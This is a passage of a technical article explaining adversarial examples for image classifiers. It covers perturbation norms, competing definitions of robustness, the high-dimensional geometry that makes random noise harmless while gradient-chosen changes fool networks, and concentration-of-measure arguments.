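# Adversarial examples in high-dimensional spaces: why nearly all small changes to an input are harmless and a chosen one is not

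## What an adversarial example is and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input with a small change deliberately chosen to make a classifier mislabel it. A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure tunes the parameters until the outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. A good network labels nearly all new photographs of the same kind correctly, and small random changes hardly affect its labels, but for almost every photograph there is a small change that makes the network mislabel it. The explanation seems to lie partly in how networks learn and partly in the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions.

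### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported the effect in neural networks in 2013, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change to each that would turn the label into "ostrich". They found one every time, and a person could not see the difference. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the changes averaged 0.0065 over 64 photographs. If that figure is a root-mean-square change per pixel value, as in their other experiments, it is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

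The search tried to minimise the length of the change while making the network give the target label and keeping every pixel in its legal range. In general, nobody can solve this optimisation problem exactly for a neural network, so the changes the search found may not be the shortest.

Small changes can fool even an accurate network. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, a small network with a test error of 1.64% misclassified every training digit after changes averaging 0.058 per pixel. The same changes can also fool a separately trained network. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the data, enlarged the changes that fooled one network to 0.1 per pixel, and tested the altered digits on the other. The second network misclassified 43% of them, compared with 2.7% of digits altered by random noise of the same size.

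Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) approached the subject from computer security in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that they later reposted. They trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted pixel values and compares the sum with a threshold, to tell 3s from 7s. Then they altered a 3 step by step in whatever direction lowered its score fastest, limiting the total change to 5,000 grey levels across the 784 pixels. The classifier soon classified it as a 7, though the change was easy to see and the image looked little like a 7. The more practical half of the paper concerned detectors of malicious PDF files, where adding 5 to 10 keywords to a file was almost always enough to get it past a linear detector.

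The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) rightly stresses that adversarial machine learning began before the neural-network results. Spammers and the designers of spam filters had been trying to outwit each other for years. The AlexNet result was new because the attacker had to change the input so little.

### How large a change is

An image with $d$ pixel values is a point in a $d$-dimensional input space, and $d$ is the input dimension. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, consists of 32 × 32 photographs with three colour values per pixel, so $d = 3{,}072$. For photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, $d = 150{,}528$. The attacker moves the point $x$ to $x' = x + \delta$, and most papers measure $\delta$ in one of two norms:

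$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm that the attacker may use. A budget means nothing until one names the norm, because in high dimensions the two come far apart. Take the usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, 8/255, which is eight brightness levels. An attacker who uses all of it on every coordinate produces a change of Euclidean length

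$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.0314 \times 55.4 \approx 1.74.$$

$\|\delta\|_2$ can reach $\sqrt{d}$ times $\|\delta\|_\infty$, so at $d = 150{,}528$ an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 allows a Euclidean length of about 6.1. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the expected squared distance between two uniformly random points in the cube of all possible inputs as $d/6$, which for CIFAR-10 means a distance of about 22.6. Changing every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image by eight brightness levels, which a viewer will often miss, moves it about 1.7, or a thirteenth of that distance.

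The common ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An attacker can use it to change all 3,072 coordinates by a little over two brightness levels each, or to change one colour value by half its range. So neither this budget nor the ℓ∞ budget contains the other, although *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of 186 robust models, treats ℓ2 at 0.5 as the weaker threat.

The limited precision of digital images provides a decent argument for using the ℓ∞ norm. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out that an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to react when every pixel changes by less than that. They changed the label GoogLeNet gave to a photograph using a perturbation of ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in that network's encoding. This argument doesn't justify a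 budget of eight levels, for which the only justification is that people still see the same object. Norms also measure only roughly how different two images look to people. A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same but can lie far outside either budget.

### Three definitions of failure

Write $f(x)$ for the classifier's label and $c(x)$ for the true label, the one a careful person would give. It is less obvious than it sounds what it means for $f$ to get $x'$ wrong. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three conditions in use:

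- Prediction change: $f(x') \neq f(x)$. The label changes, whether or not either label is right.
- Error region: $f(x') \neq c(x')$. The changed input is itself an error.
- Corrupted instance: $f(x') \neq c(x)$. The changed input no longer gets the true label of the original.

If the classifier is right about the original, $f(x) = c(x)$, and the change is too small to alter the true label, $c(x') = c(x)$, then $f(x)$, $c(x)$ and $c(x')$ are all the same label and the three conditions are equivalent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, note that both assumptions nearly always hold for an accurate classifier and a small budget, so experimenters usually don't need to choose between the conditions.

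Theorists need to specify which definition of an adversarial example they use, because the definitions disagree even for a perfect classifier, whose prediction $f$ always equals the true label $c$. Consider a series of pictures that turns a cat into a dog by tiny steps. Let $x$ be the last cat and $x'$ the first dog. The classifier labels both correctly, but $f(x')$ differs from both $f(x)$ and $c(x)$, so $x'$ counts as adversarial under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. The error-region definition requires $f(x') \neq c(x')$, so under it a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples. A theorem about error regions therefore has to assume that the classifier makes some mistakes.

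The choice of definition can also change whether an imperfect classifier counts as robust, as Diochnos and colleagues show with strings of random bits. Let the true label be "yes" exactly when 5 particular bits are all 1, and let the classifier say "yes" only when those 5 and 95 others are all 1. In a typical string about 50 of the 100 bits are 0, so an attacker needs about 50 flips to change the prediction. The attacker can create an error with far fewer flips, 2.5 on average, by setting the 5 relevant bits to 1. The true label is then "yes", but the classifier still says "no". This classifier is robust by the prediction-change definition and nearly as robust by the corrupted-instance definition, but fragile by the error-region definition. The definitions disagree because a few flips can change the true label. FIND-S, a textbook learning algorithm, often learns rules like this one, with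 too many conditions.

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition, which seems right for theory because it is the only one of the three that guarantees an actual mistake. But it requires the true label of the altered input, which datasets don't include. Benchmarks use the original input's label instead, on the assumption that the budget is too small for the true label to change.

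### The error set and the distance to it

Let $E$ be the error set, the set of all inputs with $f(x) \neq c(x)$. Two numbers describe it for the purposes of this subject, and Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, were careful to keep them apart. One is its probability, $\mu(E)$, the chance that an input drawn from the data falls inside it. This is the ordinary error rate on new inputs. The other is the mean distance from such an input to the nearest error,

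$$D(E) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{dist}(x, E)\big],$$

where $\operatorname{dist}(x,E)$ is the ℓ2 distance from $x$ to the closest point of $E$. A test set measures $\mu(E)$ and gives no direct information about $D(E)$. For a plain convolutional network on MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues measured an error rate of 0.7% and a mean distance of 1.3. The older MNIST result fits with this: 0.058 per pixel over 784 pixels is a length of about 1.6.

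Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly at every point within the budget. If the budget is too small to change the true label, this share equals the probability that $\operatorname{dist}(x,E)$ exceeds ε in the chosen norm. Nobody can check every point in a ball of 3,072 dimensions, so testers run attacks and count the inputs on which all of them fail. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, that count gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where these did not.

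For this reason, weak attacks have made many defences look more robust than they are. The usual remedy is to test with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them as two versions of projected gradient descent (repeated gradient steps, pulled back inside the perturbation budget), a boundary attack and a method called Square Attack. A standard CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues examined has 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images, but its robust accuracy against AutoAttack is 0% at 8/255.

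A guarantee in the other direction has to come from the function itself. The Lipschitz constant of a function $g$ is the largest rate at which its output can change per unit of change in its input, the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\| \le L\,\|\delta\|$$

holds for all $x$ and $\delta$. If a classifier decides between two classes by the sign of a score $g(x)$, no change shorter than $|g(x)|/L$ can flip its decision. A small $L$ thus rules out nearby adversarial examples, while a large one proves nothing either way. Szegedy and colleagues computed upper bounds for the eight weight layers of AlexNet, and these multiply to nearly 800,000, which is no use as a guarantee.

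Adversarial training is the main method for raising robust accuracy: at each step one attacks the current model and trains it on the resulting adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a game with two nested parts,

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

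in which $L$ is now the training loss (a measure of how wrong the output is), $y$ the correct label and θ the model's parameters. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks they had. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison by Bunzel reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255, with 93.6% on unaltered images. That is a lot of progress, and it still leaves about a quarter of the test images either misclassified outright or within eight brightness levels of an error.

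### Small probability, small distance

In two dimensions, $\mu(E)$ and $D(E)$ behave as expected. Gilmer and colleagues used a toy task whose inputs lie on two concentric circles, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must identify which circle a point is on. A network they trained on 100 points made no errors. Suppose instead that a classifier misclassifies a single arc covering 1% of the inner circle. The mean straight-line distance from a random point on that circle to the arc is about 1.25, more than the radius. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can reach the arc from roughly another 3% of the circle, and the remaining points are safe.

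This intuition fails even in the plane if we cut the same 1% into a hundred slivers and space them evenly around the circle, because the mean distance then drops to about 0.015. But in two dimensions a small error set is close to every point only if its pieces are spread all around the circle, and there is no evident reason why training would spread them that way.

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that a neural network's errors are extremely improbable and yet dense, "much like the rational numbers", but admitted they did not understand this deeply. In many high-dimensional distributions, almost all the probability lies close to any set that holds at least half of it. Later work on this property, called concentration of measure, suggested that adversarial examples can exist without errors being scattered so finely.

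Gilmer and colleagues then ran the two-circle task in 500 dimensions, with spheres in place of circles. Their network made no errors on 20 million random test points, which puts $\mu(E)$ at around one in ten million or less. An attack restricted to the sphere, so that the true label never changed, still found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. The attack can miss nearer errors, so the true $D(E)$ is at most 0.18. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were about seven times as far apart. An error set can therefore be so improbable that millions of random draws never hit it and still have a point close to nearly every input.

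## Why random changes are harmless and a chosen direction is not

Random changes to an input seldom reach the errors near it, because in a space of thousands of dimensions nearly every direction is close to perpendicular to the direction that leads to them. A few lines of arithmetic show this for a linear classifier, and much of that arithmetic also holds for real networks.

### The arithmetic of a flat boundary

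Let a linear classifier decide by the sign of $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is a vector of $d$ weights and $b$ is a constant. A change $\delta$ moves the score by

$$w \cdot \delta = \|w\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2 \cos\theta,$$

where θ is the angle between the change and $w$. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε points the change straight along $w$, or straight against it, and moves the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. No other change of that length moves it further.

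If the direction of the change is random, we can find its cosine with $w$ by rotating the coordinate axes so that the first one points along $w$. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the cosine is the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $1/d$, and the cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. A random change of length ε therefore moves the score by about $\varepsilon\|w\|_2/\sqrt{d}$, and is as likely to move it in the harmless direction as in the harmful one. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels.

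Luck doesn't help much either. For any $c$ from 0 to about 0.7, the chance that a random direction has a cosine of at least $c$ with a fixed one is at most

$$(1-c^2)^{d/2} \le e^{-dc^2/2}.$$

To see why, take a ball of radius 1 and keep only the points whose direction from the centre has a cosine of at least $c$ with the chosen direction. These points form a cone with a rounded end, and the cone's share of the ball's volume is the chance that a random direction meets this condition. The cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, which has $(1-c^2)^{d/2}$ times the volume of the original ball, so the chance is at most $(1-c^2)^{d/2}$. For $c = 0.1$, an angle of about 84 degrees, this bound is about 2 in 10 million at $d = 3{,}072$ and about $3 \times 10^{-329}$ at $d = 150{,}528$.

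If the boundary between the classes is a plane at distance $r$ from the input, a random change of length $\rho$ crosses it only when the cosine of the angle between the change and the shortest path to the plane is at least $r/\rho$. So noise ten times as long as the shortest harmful change flips the label of a CIFAR-10-sized input with a probability of at most about 2 in 10 million. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, prove a bound half as large, $\tfrac12(1 - r^2/\rho^2)^{d/2}$, for noise drawn uniformly from a $d$-dimensional ball of radius $\rho$.

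This argument explains the ratio between random and chosen changes, but not why $r$ is small. A classifier whose boundary was far from every image would have the same ratio of $\sqrt{d}$, but no small change to an image, even a chosen one, would alter its output.

### Small changes that add up

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε, and raises the score most by moving each one by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. This changes the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues built their explanation of adversarial examples on this sum. If the weights have average absolute value $a$, the score changes by $\varepsilon a d$, which grows in proportion to the dimension $d$ while no pixel changes by more than ε. Random signs change the score by only about $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, which is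 smaller by a factor of up to $\sqrt{d}$. For weights with a bell-shaped distribution, the factor is about $0.8\sqrt{d}$, or 44 for CIFAR-10.

The change in score that an attacker can cause grows with $d$, but this alone does not make a linear classifier fragile, because the score of the unaltered image is also a sum of $d$ terms. If the image's pixels align well with the weights, that score grows with $d$ too, and the extra pixels give the attacker no advantage. The classifier is fragile when the image is much less aligned with the weights than the attacker's change is.

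A neural network isn't linear, but over a short distance it is often close to linear, and its gradient then takes the place of $w$. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the training loss rises as each pixel value rises. The attack needs only one gradient, which can be computed efficiently by backpropagation, the procedure also used in training. For a linear classifier with two classes, the method is exact. The attack at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of one such classifier, which distinguished 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 per pixel is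 plainly visible, but Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits easily.

Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesize that neural networks are too linear to resist this kind of attack. Designers choose nearly linear units because they make networks easier to train. The success of a single gradient step supports the hypothesis. So does the finding that, as ε increased along the attack direction, the class scores of a maxout network followed nearly straight line segments and the wrong label persisted over a wide range. These broad regions of error are evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' guess that errors are scattered like the rational numbers. The hypothesis also fits the tendency of different models to make the same mistakes. When the maxout network and a shallow linear model both misclassified an adversarial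 example, they agreed on the wrong label 84.6% of the time. The maxout network and a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near a learned centre, agreed 54.3% of the time.

This evidence seems to support the claim that networks are locally linear more strongly than the claim that linearity is the root cause of adversarial examples. One gradient step will work against any network whose decision boundary is close to the input, as long as the network is roughly linear between the two. The hypothesis doesn't explain why training puts the boundary so close. Goodfellow and colleagues also note that a network with a hidden layer, unlike a linear model, can represent functions that resist small changes. So the near-linear behaviour comes from how people build and train networks rather than from a limit on what networks can represent.

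### Curved boundaries and half-blind attackers

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), worked out how much of the $\sqrt{d}$ gap remains when the boundary is curved, for a range of attackers. Each attacker gets a random $m$-dimensional subspace of the input space and can pick the best change inside it. With $m = 1$ this is random noise along a line, and with $m = d$ it is the full attack. They call the cases in between "semi-random" noise.

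With a flat boundary, the attacker does best to follow the projection of $w$ onto the subspace. A random subspace of dimension $m$ captures about $m/d$ of the squared length of $w$, so the projection is shorter than $w$ by a factor of about $\sqrt{m/d}$, and the attacker has to go further by the inverse of that:

$$r_m \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\; r.$$

An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions thus needs a change only ten times as long as the shortest one. Fawzi and colleagues prove that this rule holds with high probability, up to constants that don't depend on $d$ and are close to 1 once $m$ reaches a few hundred. For a single random line, the constants are very loose because the line can run almost parallel to the boundary. In the setting they plot, the bounds run from about $0.3\sqrt{d}$ to $33\sqrt{d}$ times $r$.

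For curved boundaries, let $R$ be the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side at every point. A flat boundary has an infinite $R$. The rule carries over, with slightly wider constants, if

$$R \ge 5\,\zeta\,\frac{d}{m}\,r,$$

where ζ is close to 1 for large $m$. The geometry behind this is simple. The attacker travels a distance of about $\sqrt{d/m}\,r$, mostly sideways, and over that distance a boundary of radius $R$ bends away by roughly $(d/m)\,r^2/2R$. The bend has to be small compared with $r$, or the attacker arrives and finds that the boundary has moved off. This is a demanding condition. For $m = d/100$ the radius must be at least 500 times the distance to the boundary, and for a single random direction in CIFAR-10 it must be over 15,000 times that distance, before one even counts ζ, which is large when $m = 1$. The condition applies only to boundaries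 between the predicted class and each of its close rivals, so the sharp corners where two such boundaries meet don't violate it.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on four networks of the time: small LeNet networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the larger VGG-F and VGG-19 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For 1,000 images per network, they searched for the shortest harmful change inside a random subspace and the shortest one anywhere. They divided the first length by the second, then divided the result by $\sqrt{d/m}$, so a perfect fit would give 1. The averages were between 1.00 and 1.10 for $m$ from $d/4$ down to $d/100$. The spread grew as $m$ fell, with a standard deviation of 0.34 for the MNIST network at the smallest $m$.

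The fit is very good, but only for subspaces of at least 1% of the dimensions. They drew two-dimensional slices of the boundaries near random test images instead of measuring the curvature, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. The boundaries looked flat in these slices except at the corners. The best evidence for flatness is probably the fit, which would be hard to explain if the boundaries bent sharply within about ten times the distance $r$.

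The semi-random result also means that an attacker doesn't need the exact harmful direction. In one demonstration, the allowed changes were combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes, with about one pattern for every 228 input dimensions. A combination too faint to see changed the classifier's label from "potflower" to "pineapple". Words are not random directions, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover this case.

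### Accuracy, stability and vulnerability at once

Fawzi and colleagues take one correctly classified image and compare distances around it. Sutton and colleagues start from the data and ask whether a classifier can be accurate, stable under random noise and vulnerable to attack, all with high probability.

Their basic model has two classes, each spread over a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. The centres are $2a$ apart, and the classifier splits the space with a plane halfway between them. If each class fills its ball evenly, three of their theorems give the following, with ε the length of a chosen change and ρ the greatest length of a random one:

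| Event | Upper bound on its probability | With $d = 3{,}072$, $a = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = \rho = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier mislabels a new point | $\tfrac12(1-a^2)^{d/2}$ | 1 in 10 million |
| No change of length up to ε gives a wrong label | $\tfrac12(1-(\varepsilon-a)^2)^{d/2}$ | 1 in 10 million |
| A random change of length up to ρ gives a wrong label | $\big(1-(\tfrac{a}{1+\rho})^2\big)^{d/2}$ | 2 in 100,000 |

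In the first row, a plane separates nearly all points of the two classes, even though the classes are balls of radius 1 whose centres are only 0.2 apart. This is possible because the position of a random point along the line joining the centres varies by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.018. Each class therefore sits almost entirely in a thin slab through the middle of its ball, and the two slabs are 0.2 apart. Nearly every point lies about 0.1 from the boundary, which is very little compared with the typical distance of 1.4 between two random points of the same class. A change of 0.2 directly towards the boundary is enough to cross it, while a random change of the same size moves the point towards or away from the boundary by only about 0.004.

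In this model, the gradient of a smoothed version of the classifier points exactly along the shortest route to the boundary. A change that carries one point well past the boundary also moves most other points of its class across it. Sutton and colleagues extend the results to uneven densities and to boundaries that are slightly warped planes, though the bounds are weaker.

The gap between random and chosen changes disappears if there is no margin between the classes. Sutton and colleagues cut a ball in half, make each half a class, and let the flat faces touch. Most points then lie within about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the boundary, and noise of a fixed length moves them toward or away from it by about the same amount, so the chance that noise flips a label doesn't fall to zero as the dimension grows. With any fixed margin between the halves, that chance does fall to zero, even if the margin is far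 too small to stop an attacker.

They used small convolutional networks, trained to separate pairs of classes, and two pretrained ImageNet networks. They attacked each image along its gradient and recorded the length of the smallest change that fooled the network. Then they tried 2,000 random changes, up to a fixed multiple of that length, on every image where the attack had succeeded. The last three columns give the share of those images for which at least one of the 2,000 changed the network's classification. For the first three datasets, the figures are medians over pairs of classes.

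| Test images | Fooled by the attack | Noise up to 2× | Noise up to 5× | Noise up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

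The results follow the pattern the theory predicts, including much greater stability at ImageNet's higher dimension, but noise flipped more images than it would with a flat boundary. At ten times the attack length, 2,000 draws should flip at most about 1 in 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, but they flipped 2 in 5. Much of this gap probably comes from the attack, which searched along a single direction and so overstated the distance to the nearest error. If the true distance were about 60% of the recorded one, a flat boundary would give roughly the observed rate. For the few ImageNet images that noise flipped, the attack would have had to overstate the distance more than tenfold, so curved boundaries look like a better explanation.

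### Why training on noise barely helps

Random noise seldom points in the harmful direction, in training as in testing. Goodfellow and colleagues compared training on random noise with adversarial training on MNIST. Their ordinary maxout network had an error rate of 89.4% under the fast gradient sign method. Training with ε randomly added to or subtracted from every pixel gave 86.2%, and training with uniform noise up to ε gave 90.4%. Adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9% against the same one-step attack. Their explanation is that random noise has an average dot product of zero with any fixed vector, so it often makes a training example no harder, and sometimes easier.

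Sutton and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks on about a million noisy images, from 100 passes over about 10,000 originals. By the bound above, one wouldn't expect any of those million noise vectors to have a cosine of 0.1 with a given direction. Noise that is poorly aligned with a direction can still have a large component along it if the noise is long enough. Their strongest noise had a length of about 32, so its component along any one direction was about $32/55 \approx 0.6$, comparable to the length of a successful attack, but it also largely obscured the image. When the networks classified birds against cats, this noise lowered test accuracy from 85.2% to 76.4%, while the share of correctly classified images vulnerable to attack rose from 90.0% to 92.4%.

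Sutton and colleagues conclude that noise has little effect on vulnerability. That is a bit too strong, because they counted an image as vulnerable if any attack succeeded up to length 5, which is ten times the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10. The average length of a successful attack on birds and cats rose from 0.37 to 1.05. They suggest that this may be a selection effect, since the less accurate network already misclassifies the images nearest the boundary, and the average leaves those images out. That could account for some of the rise, but we can't tell how much from their figures. The objection also concerns noise as a way of finding errors, whereas some methods average a classifier's answers over noise to get a guarantee, which doesn't require finding errors.

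### Between noise and attack

Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, measures how closely a perturbation must align with a successful attack to fool the network. Let $v$ be the unit direction of the attack. Rossolini draws a random Gaussian vector with mean $\kappa v$ and variance 1 in every coordinate, rescales it to the length of the attack, and records how often the resulting perturbation fools the network. The direction is uniformly random at $\kappa = 0$ and approaches $v$ as $\kappa$ grows. In the ℓ2 norm, its typical cosine with $v$ is $\kappa/\sqrt{d+\kappa^2}$, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates.

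On 2,000 ImageNet images, with a ResNet-50 network and changes of ℓ2 length 1, projected gradient descent with 20 steps was the strongest attack, succeeding 99.9% of the time. Noise biased towards its direction reached an error rate of 25% at κ = 68, a cosine of about 0.17. The fast gradient sign method succeeded only 80.1% of the time, but noise biased towards its direction reached the same error rate at κ = 39, a cosine of 0.10. Rossolini's own attack, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image at each step, needed κ = 31. Projected gradient descent therefore found errors in narrower regions than the other two attacks. Even so, at a cosine of 0.17, about 97% of the squared length of the change is random, and the change caused errors a quarter of the time. This agrees with what Fawzi and colleagues found for attackers confined to small subspaces.

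The ℓ∞ results look more extreme, with projected gradient descent needing κ = 244 at a budget of 4/255. That figure exaggerates how narrow the region is, because Rossolini rescales the noise by its largest coordinate. Among 150,528 Gaussian values, the largest is about 4.5 times the typical one, so the noise changes most pixels by less than a quarter of the budget, whereas the gradient sign attack changes every pixel by the full budget.

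Rossolini proposes $\kappa = d^{1/4}$, about 19 for ImageNet, as a reference point at which the changes still count as statistically plausible noise. The argument is that the error rates of individual images there still correlate fairly well with their error rates under uniform noise. But it is hard to accept these changes as noise, because their typical cosine is about 0.05, and the chance that a truly random direction has a cosine at least that large is below $10^{-84}$. By that standard, even the changes at the reference point are well aimed, though the three attacks above had error rates of only 5% to 13% there.

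Rossolini also cites Fawzi and colleagues as showing that attacks exploit sharply curved parts of the boundary, but they argued nearly the opposite. The two sets of results needn't conflict. Fawzi and colleagues looked near the shortest harmful change, where the boundary seems fairly flat. Rossolini's attacks use changes of a fixed length that may be several times the shortest one, so a strong optimiser can reach an unusual region.

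### Sampling and searching

Someone testing a model with random noise learns much less from each trial than an attacker who can read the model's score or gradient. If a flat boundary again lies at a tenth of the noise length, in 3,072 dimensions, a tester who looks only at the label needs nearly five million random draws or more, on average, to see one error. An attacker who can read the score can recover the weight vector in 3,073 evaluations by changing one coordinate at a time, and one with access to the gradient can recover it in a single computation.

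If a model makes no errors on $N$ random draws, the tester can be fairly confident that this kind of noise causes an error less than about $3/N$ of the time, but there may still be an error close by. Rossolini drew up to 700,000 random changes per image for a ResNet-50 and counted the image as a failure if even one of them fooled the network. This still found far fewer failures than the attacks did, except at large budgets. Most of the images that failed under nearly random noise were ones the network had already classified with low confidence. Rossolini found many errors near confidently classified images only by aiming the noise. A model can therefore pass every random test that anyone has time to run and still fail at the first step of an optimiser that searches for its errors.

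## Why a small set of errors lies close to almost every input

One explanation for why errors lie close to almost every input is the way inputs are distributed. In many high-dimensional distributions, any set with a probability of 1%, whatever its shape, comes within a short distance of nearly every point. If a classifier's inputs follow such a distribution and it mislabels 1% of them, then nearly every input that it labels correctly is close to one that it mislabels.

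### Concentration of measure on the sphere

The simplest case is a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, with inputs spread evenly over its surface. If we pick any direction as north, a random point's height above or below the equator is one coordinate of a random vector of length 1, so it is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. In 500 dimensions that is 0.045, and about 97% of the surface lies less than 0.1 above or below the equator. The same is true of every other equator, because the choice of north was arbitrary.

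Now take the southern half of the sphere and add every point within a distance ε of it, measured along the surface. The enlarged set covers everything except a cap around the north pole, and this cap is tiny because so little of the surface is far from the equator. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, give a lower bound on the share of the surface that the enlarged set covers:

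$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(d-1)\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

In 500 dimensions, the guarantee covers about 95% of the surface at ε = 0.1 and all but at most 0.003% of it at ε = 0.2.

The isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, which Paul Lévy proved, extends this bound to every other set that covers at least half of the surface. If such a set and a half-sphere both expand by the same distance, the set covers at least as much of the surface as the half-sphere does. A set expands across its border, and a half-sphere has the shortest border of any set with its area. Cutting the same area into stripes or specks makes the border longer, so the expanded set covers more. The bound therefore holds whatever the set's shape, which is useful for neural networks because nobody can describe the shape of their error sets.

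This property is concentration of measure, and the concentration function measures its strength. Let $A_\varepsilon$ be the set $A$ together with every point within ε of it. Then

$$\alpha(\varepsilon) = 1 - \inf\{\mu(A_\varepsilon) : \mu(A) \ge \tfrac12\}$$

is the largest probability that can lie farther than ε from a set holding at least half of the total. A distribution is concentrated if $\alpha$ falls quickly as ε grows.

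A good classifier's error set $E$ holds far less than half of the probability, so the argument needs another step, which Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) supply in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. If $\mu(E) > \alpha(\varepsilon_1)$, then more than half of all inputs lie within $\varepsilon_1$ of an error. Otherwise, the inputs farther than $\varepsilon_1$ from every error would hold at least half of the probability, so all but at most $\alpha(\varepsilon_1)$ of the probability would lie within $\varepsilon_1$ of them. Since $E$ holds more than $\alpha(\varepsilon_1)$, some error would lie within $\varepsilon_1$ of one of these inputs, which is a contradiction. Because the inputs within $\varepsilon_1$ of an error hold more than half of the probability, enlarging that set by a further $\varepsilon_2$ takes in all but at most $\alpha(\varepsilon_2)$ of it.

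On the 500-dimensional sphere with an error rate of 1%, the bound above gives 0.13 for each step. At least half of the points therefore lie within 0.13 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 0.26. Two random points on this sphere are typically 1.4 apart.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues chose their two-sphere task because the distribution and the true label of every point are known exactly. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions, equally likely to come from a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. They trained it for a million steps, using 50 new points at each step, or 50 million in all. The network made no errors on 20 million test points drawn equally from the two spheres.

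The attack takes gradient steps that raise the loss, rescales the point to its original length after each step, and stops at the first error. The rescaling keeps the point on the sphere, so the errors the attack found, at a mean distance of 0.18, all lie on the data manifold, the surface that genuine inputs occupy. Several researchers had suggested that adversarial examples lie off this surface, and had built defences on that idea.

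Two-dimensional slices through the centre of the spheres help explain how errors can be rare yet close to almost every input. On a random slice, the network's boundary was nearly a circle midway between the two spheres. On a slice through two perpendicular adversarial directions, the network misclassified every point where the slice met the outer sphere. These points form a circle, which takes up almost none of the sphere's 499-dimensional surface, so random test points never land near it.

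Gilmer and colleagues proved an upper bound on the mean distance to an error. For any model with an accuracy $p$ of at least one half on the inner sphere,

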